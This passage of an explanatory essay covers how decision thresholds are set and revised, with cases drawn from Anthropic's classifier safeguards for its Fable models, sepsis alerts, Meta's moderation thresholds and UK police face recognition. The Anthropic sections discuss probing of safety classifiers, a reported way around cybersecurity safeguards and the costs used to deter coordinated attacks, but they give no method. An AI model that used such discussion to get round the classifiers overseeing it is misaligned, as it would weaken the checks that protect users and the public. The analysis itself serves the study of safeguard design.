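Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

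This explanation fits the theory of strategic classification. A notice tells people which side of the threshold they are on, which makes it easier to adapt, and a wider margin can compensate for this. But hiding the notice also prevents harmless users from finding and reporting errors. An engineer who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether a classifier caused it, and nobody outside the company can check the claim that false positives are very rare. The 0.03% figure does not confirm that claim, because it counts all affected traffic, both harmless and harmful.

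A hidden false positive can also do more damage than a visible hand-over, because a user who doesn't know the advice is worse may rely on it instead of looking for help elsewhere. Anthropic was right to reverse the policy, even though doing so meant more visible errors. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred that the company drop this category of restriction entirely.

Anthropic has since made probing more expensive. In June, it did not charge for input when a classifier blocked a request before the model produced any output. By October, it charged for such blocks in biology, frontier AI development and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. In the formula above, the charge raises k, the cost of lowering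 a score. Harmless users also pay it when a classifier wrongly flags them, although Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in these categories.

### The return in July and the later revisions

On 12 June, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

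According to Anthropic, the reported method gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, which less capable models could also do. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Because the 99% figure covers only a known method that the classifier was trained to stop, it is little evidence of how the classifier would perform against a method nobody has reported yet. Anthropic also says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

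On 7 August, Anthropic announced narrower biology safeguards. It had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data prepared from the rules. In its tests, biology hand-overs fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology would now usually pass, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. Flagged biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5.

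If the new classifier flagged nothing that the old one had let through, it now lets through about 85% of the biology requests that were handed over under the old one in those tests. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so readers cannot tell how many of the requests it now lets through are harmful. Anthropic has also described the 85% in two different ways. In August, it was the fall in all biology-related hand-overs. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, describes it as the fall in how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

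With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, but not the development of exploits. It told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it described the 60% as a reduction in false positives. These measures differ because some of the earlier interventions stopped requests that Anthropic meant to block at the time but now permits.

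Such revisions can change the threshold, the model, or the definition of a category. Moving the threshold trades misses against false positives along the same ROC curve. Retraining the model produces a new curve and may reduce both kinds of error. Redefining a category changes which requests count as real events, so the error rates before and after measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic reports | Part of the system |
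|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A much wider margin than before | Threshold, training or both; not specified |
| Mid-June | A visible hand-over in place of hidden limits | Action |
| 30 June | A new classifier to stop a reported method | Model |
| 7 August | New biology rules, training data and classifier | Category and model |
| September | Searches for vulnerabilities allowed; more precise safeguards | Category; other changes not specified |

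Anthropic's diagrams show the August change as a boundary moving to allow more requests. The company does not report changing a threshold, though raising one could have this effect. A developer can also create or shrink a margin through the training labels alone, by teaching the model to give borderline requests high or low scores.

### Is the margin worth its cost?

The argument for a wide margin is that a miss could do serious harm. Anthropic said that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. This is a strong argument for a temporary setting, because most people lost little and got the model sooner.

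It does not establish how wide the margin should be. The formula uses the average harm from one missed request, and most missed requests lead to no attack. Suppose an attack would be as bad as ten billion needless hand-overs, and one missed request in a million led to an attack. The average miss would then do as much harm as 10,000 needless hand-overs. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the average harm would be ten times greater and the best threshold about ten times lower. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, and checking whether scores near 0.0001 are calibrated would take an enormous labelled sample.

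The calculation should also count only the harm that the stronger model adds. If an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model or an ordinary search, blocking the request prevents no harm. Anthropic applies this reasoning across its models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 does not hand biology questions over to another model, because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5.5, which is more capable in biology than Opus 5, has classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

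Strict thresholds also hinder people doing legitimate work. In October, Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development. Meanwhile, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how the company's own researchers used Mythos and Opus models to design proteins. Delaying a medicine can also harm patients, even though nobody will trace that harm to a classifier.

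In cybersecurity, false positives can make people less safe by stopping defenders from finding flaws, which then stay open to attackers. Anthropic cites the security community's view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, which is a good reason for the change it made in September.

One of Anthropic's benchmarks gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards hinder programmers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. They are the same model with different safeguards, so the safeguards probably account for much of the gap, though some of it may be chance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in the next version, the gap on a test of scientific research was only 0.7 points. An average like this is a poor guide to the effect on a virologist, whose work falls almost entirely within the restricted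 area.

The large fall in biology hand-overs within two months suggests that many of the early ones happened because the classifier could not yet separate schoolwork from dangerous research. The old margin is no longer justified for requests that the classifier can now separate. It is easier to justify for professional virology, where the same question can come from a vaccine developer or someone planning an attack, and even a better classifier may not be able to tell them apart from the text.

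### Different thresholds for different users

Knowing who sent a request can help when the text alone doesn't show whether the sender intends harm. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 from the public is harmful, compared with one in ten million from researchers whose identity and work somebody has checked. If missing a harmful request does as much harm as 10,000 needless hand-overs, the likelihood ratio needed to flag a request is about 10 for the public and about 1,000 for a verified researcher. A request 50 times as common among harmful users as among harmless ones should therefore trigger a hand-over for the public but not for the researcher. The gap between the two thresholds should be even wider if a needless hand-over burdens a researcher more than a member of the public.

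Anthropic uses this approach in its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, through which vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for access to models with fewer restrictions in their field. By November 2026, these models included Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. The life sciences programme relaxes only the safeguards relevant to that work. For everyone else, Fable 5.2 still sends many cybersecurity and biology queries to Opus models.

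People can also adapt to verification. Verification makes an account more valuable to someone who intends harm, and an employee of an approved organisation may misuse their access. If the share of harmful requests from verified users rose to the public's level, the only reason left to treat them more leniently would be that a needless hand-over harms them more than it harms other users. The operator therefore has to keep checking how verified users behave, and should relax only the restrictions that would prevent them from doing their work.

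Verification also favours people whom an institution can vouch for. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, though it planned to expand access. An independent researcher, or a laboratory in a country without access, may ask the same question as an approved company, for the same reason, and get the weaker model's answer.

Anthropic also says that it is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5 to block fewer legitimate requests. This could help users who belong to no approved organisation, but the company does not specify the signals in that statement. Someone rejected by an application programme knows what they applied for, whereas a user with a low trust signal may never learn why they get a different response from other users who ask the same question.

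## After deployment: changing scores, new model versions and control of the threshold

Anthropic revised Fable 5's safeguards several times within three months of launch. Most thresholds get less attention and stay the same while the cases being scored, the base rate and the model change. Any of these changes can make the old threshold a bad one.

### The same threshold under new conditions

In a second invented system, the scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve centred on 0.30, and those of real events follow one centred on 0.60. Both have a standard deviation of 0.10. The threshold is 0.50 and the base rate is 1%. The threshold is two standard deviations above the harmless average, so 2.3% of harmless cases trigger the action. It is one standard deviation below the average for real events, so the detection rate is 84%. This threshold minimises expected loss if a miss is about 22 times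 as bad as a false positive.

The table shows what happens in 100,000 cases if one thing changes and the threshold stays at 0.50. The last column gives the best threshold after the change, assuming the same costs.

| Change | Detection rate | False positive rate | Alerts | Misses | Precision | Best threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84% | 2.3% | 3,094 | 159 | 27% | 0.50 |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.05 | 84% | 6.7% | 7,455 | 159 | 11% | 0.54 |
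| Event scores fall by 0.10 | 50% | 2.3% | 2,752 | 500 | 18% | 0.48 |
| Events become ten times rarer | 84% | 2.3% | 2,357 | 16 | 4% | 0.58 |
| New version adds 0.04 to every score | 92% | 5.5% | 6,344 | 81 | 14% | 0.54 |

The second and third rows are examples of distribution shift, a change in the cases a system receives. A dirty camera lens, for example, could lower the scores of real pedestrians. Moving the threshold to 0.48 would then raise the detection rate only from 50% to 58%. Cleaning the lens would be better than lowering the threshold further, because returning to 84% would require a threshold of 0.40 and increase false alarms from about 2,250 to about 15,700.

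When events become rarer, both error rates stay the same but precision falls to 4%. The harm an error causes can also change while the scores stay the same. Ferri and colleagues give the example of a production line, where the harm from an undetected fault depends on the product and the deadline.

### A new model version

The last row of the table describes a software update. The new version ranks every case exactly as the old one did, so its ROC curve is the same, but it produces more than twice as many alerts. It adds about 41 false alarms for each extra event caught, when the assumed costs justify only 22. Someone who counted only misses would wrongly conclude that the update had improved the system.

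Raising the threshold to 0.54 restores the old decisions. An engineer who doesn't know the size of the shift can run both versions on the same 100,000 recent cases and set the new version's threshold so that it flags 3,094 of them, as the old version did.

Real updates usually change the ranking too, so matching the number of alerts keeps the workload the same but may change the error rates. To compare the two versions, the engineer needs to label only the cases on which they disagree, because cases that both flag or both ignore add the same number of errors to each.

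A shift of 0.04 in a model's scores is more dangerous than a complete change of scale because the old threshold still looks plausible. A change of scale is easy to notice. For example, nobody would apply Cognitec's face-match threshold of 0.80 to Idemia's scores, which run into the thousands. If a supplier hosts the model, the operator should be able to keep using the old version until the comparison with the new version is finished.

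### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the patients scored by Epic's first sepsis model changed, while the model and the threshold stayed the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They used a threshold of 6 throughout, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

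Three weeks before that week, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 35% fewer patients (6,634) and 43% more alerts (1,363 a day), so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Wong and colleagues say that cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients in the hospitals, can explain the higher share. The loss of healthier patients cannot explain all of the increase, because the share would have risen only to 14% even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients, or from higher scores for similar patients.

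The study did not test the accuracy of the alerts, so the extra ones may have been correct. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The pause was defensible even if the alerts were correct, because many hospitals respond to them with procedures designed for bacterial sepsis, which may not suit COVID-19.

### What an operator can monitor without knowing the outcomes

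A system's operator can count alerts without waiting to learn which were correct, but should compare the count with the number of cases the system handles. In the week after the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had 911 alerts a day, well within the earlier range. But the share of patients with an alert had already reached 11%, higher than in any of the previous eight weeks.

The alert rate is much less useful for noticing a fall in detection. In the invented system, lower event scores more than triple the misses but reduce alerts by only 11%. At 1,000 cases a day, the average would fall from 31 alerts to 27 or 28. Chance alone typically moves the daily count by 5 or 6, so it would take more than three weeks to distinguish the fall from chance variation.

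Operators can also track the distribution of all scores. The software update raises the average score from 0.303 to 0.343, which is easy to detect. The fall in event scores lowers the average only from 0.303 to 0.302, because just 1% of cases are real events. Rescoring a fixed set of stored cases after each update helps separate the two causes, since any change in those cases' scores must come from the software.

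Operators often learn the outcome only for cases the system flagged. Police officers speak to the person who set off an alert, and users appeal when a platform deletes their posts, but there is no similar check on a wanted person who walks past undetected or a threatening post that stays online. An operator can therefore know the system's precision well without knowing its miss rate. Raising the threshold usually increases precision, so a system can look better on the available evidence while it misses more events.

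### Checking cases below the threshold

The remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that did not trigger the action. In the invented system, about 1 in 610 of these is a missed event, so a sample of about 1,830 has a 95% chance of containing at least one missed event. Finding about 15 missed events, enough to estimate their number to within about 50%, takes about 9,400 cases. If events were ten times rarer, this would take about 95,000 cases.

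Sampling more heavily just below the threshold reduces the work. Cases with scores from 0.40 to 0.50 make up 14% of the unflagged cases but include 136 of the 159 misses. About 1,540 cases from this band would be enough to estimate its misses to the same precision.

The operator still needs to sample some cases with lower scores, because a shift can move real events into that range. When event scores fall by 0.10, the number of misses below 0.40 rises from 23 to 159. To estimate the total, the operator weights each sampled case by one divided by its chance of selection.

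This method works only if somebody can find out the truth about an unflagged case. A reviewer can read a post, and a hospital eventually learns what happened to most of its patients, but police cannot identify every passer-by.

### Meta's higher thresholds

A threshold for removing posts determines how much permitted speech a company deletes by mistake and how much abuse it leaves online. Engineers can measure this tradeoff, but choosing where to set the threshold is a policy decision.

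In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced such a decision. Truth on the Market's *Meta's Announcement the Return of Online Free Speech* (2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". He called this a trade-off, because the filters would also catch less.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) confirms that the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems. It also required several layers of review before some removals, switched off systems that made too many mistakes, and relied more on users' reports for less severe violations. Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It said it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second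 Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

Social Media Today objects that less enforcement inevitably produces fewer mistakes but lets more harmful content through. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, Meta's removals fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million for hateful conduct and from 7.9 million to 5.1 million for bullying and harassment, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Meta also rewrote its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, so some of the drop in that category reflects a changed definition rather than a higher threshold.

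Precision is a fairer measure of mistakes, since it does not improve simply because a company removes less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% respectively for the end of June 2026. The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so the improvement may be large or very small. The comparison is rough because the December 2024 estimate left out action against large-scale spam attacks.

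To measure harmful content that stays online, Meta has reviewers label samples of posts and calculates its prevalence. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, the company has reported these figures:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---:|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
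| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The latest figure is about three times the first, but the change in labelling makes it impossible to say how much of the rise is real. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes an earlier increase that also came from better training of reviewers. But the explanation for late 2025 in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows that detection settings affect how much violent content people see. In the same quarter, a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Prevalence stayed about the same for most other kinds of violation.

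The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much larger change in Facebook comments directed at members of the US House of Representatives. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) describes the study, which used language models to classify nearly 8 million comments directed at 100 members, half from each party. Threats rose from 1,800 in the six months before Meta reduced moderation to 7,600 in the six months after. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that all abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000.

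However, the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, after Meta began recommending more political content. As a share of all comments, threats rose by about 66% and abuse by about 28%, much less than the fourfold and threefold rises in the headlines. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the higher thresholds from that of the new audience or a more hostile political climate.

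The classification's reported accuracy of about 79% makes more sense as the share of flagged comments that really were abusive than as the share of all comments labelled correctly. Under the second reading, 21% of all comments would have the wrong label, far more than the roughly 0.1% that are threats.

Meta questioned the study's conclusions and said the prevalence of hate speech had been stable throughout 2025. Both the study and Meta can be right, because an average over all of Facebook may barely move when abuse of a few hundred politicians increases. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, raised a similar concern about countries in crisis. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and asked it to assess whether less automated detection would have uneven effects around the world.

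Meta's figures support its claim that it makes fewer mistakes, but they do not show how many harmful posts it leaves up for each mistake it avoids. If Meta had simply stopped making a random share of its December 2024 removals, it would have left up four to nine violating posts for each mistaken removal avoided. Raising a threshold should leave up fewer, because it prevents the least certain removals. Labelling a sample of posts that scored between the old and new thresholds would show how many fewer.

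### How UK police set the threshold for live face recognition

At least thirteen UK police forces have used live face recognition, according to the UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025). No law sets their thresholds. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police have used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024, up from an earlier minimum of 0.6. South Wales Police also use 0.64, and officers can lower it only if they give "a full rationale" in their application to deploy the system. Essex Police use a threshold of 55.

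Essex uses Corsight's software and the other two forces use NEC's. The two products score on different scales, so the Essex setting is not necessarily looser than the others. Essex Police had earlier promised a setting of "0.6 or above". According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of NEC's software.

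The force later commissioned two tests of its own system. In the first, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused data that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 for a test of NEC's software. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, it found a detection rate of 89% and a false positive rate of 0.017%, or 1 in 5,700. In the second, University of Cambridge researchers found that, with the threshold at 55, the system identified just over half of the people on the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives both results. The large difference between these detection rates shows that such a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

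Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains why the force chose 55. The laboratory had found no statistically significant differences between groups at 55, 60 or 65. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss dangerous offenders more often. A threshold of 51 would increase identifications by 1.7% and false alerts by 0.23%, which he thought was not necessarily worthwhile. If the 0.23% is a share of faces scanned, there would be 230 more false alerts per 100,000 faces, more than twice the total the national limit allows.

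Few operators publish such a full account of a threshold, but its conclusion on equality is stronger than the evidence supports. Computer Weekly reports that the Cambridge study found the system significantly more likely to identify black participants than others. Essex Police say there is no evidence of disparity in outcomes. But the force does not routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so its deployment records cannot show whether the system misses people from some groups more often.

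Essex Police (2026) let an authorising officer, normally a superintendent or above, set the minimum threshold for each deployment. The officer should ordinarily choose a value that showed no bias in tests, but can go lower if the intelligence justifies it and the written authority gives full reasons. A chief officer can veto the deployment. No court has to approve a lower setting, and police chiefs decided among themselves to reverse the stricter threshold for the national photograph database. Written reasons are useful only if somebody outside the operation reads them, so an independent body should at least review every reduction afterwards.

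The national limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces is a weak safeguard. The Metropolitan Police made three million scans in 2024–25, so the limit would have allowed about 3,000 false alerts alongside the 2,067 correct ones. Corsight says Essex Police had no false matches in 353,000 scans after the force resumed deployments in April 2026. At the laboratory's rate there would have been about 60, but that rate depends on the size of the watchlist and the quality of the images.

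Essex also found that false alerts sometimes call for a fix other than changing the threshold. After three in a short period, the force traced the problem to poor watchlist photographs and set the software to reject any face smaller than 100 pixels.

### Legal duties and planned changes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets no threshold or minimum detection rate for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how this was measured. The technical documentation must explain the main design choices and trade-offs, and give the accuracy for specific groups of people.

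Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop them. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police from this rule if they consider it disproportionate.

High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and users must keep the logs for at least six months. For remote face identification, the only images the minimum log must include are those that led to a match. A police force could therefore meet the requirement and still have no records for estimating how many matches its system missed. Six months of logs may also be too little to compare the current model with last year's.

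Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act does not cover policing in the UK, and its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation.

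The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application to cover changes it expects to make. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

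A plan for a sepsis alarm could, for example, allow yearly retraining if the manufacturer resets the threshold using data from recent patients and the new version meets stated limits on missed cases and false alarms. Similarly, the AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider specified and documented for the initial one. Agreeing on the test before the new version exists makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose a test that the version happens to pass.

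### What a threshold record should contain

An operator can apply the same discipline without a legal duty by keeping a short record for every threshold. For the invented system in this section, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version and threshold | Version 2, threshold 0.50 |
| Data | 100,000 labelled cases from the current site, including 1,000 real events; dates and method of selection |
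| Costs assumed | One miss is as bad as 22 false positives; who agreed to this and why |
| Error rates | Detection 84% (95% interval 82–86%), false positives 2.3% (2.2–2.4%), with separate rates for relevant groups |
| Owner | A named person who can change the threshold, and a second who must approve a change |
| Conditions for change | A new model version, a weekly alert rate outside 2.8–3.4%, more than 250 estimated misses per 100,000 cases, or a change in the base rate or costs |

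Under these conditions, the owner would have to test version 3 before release and would find that it needs a threshold of 0.54. The fall in event scores would also prompt a check, because it lowers the alert rate to 2.75% and raises the number of misses to 500.
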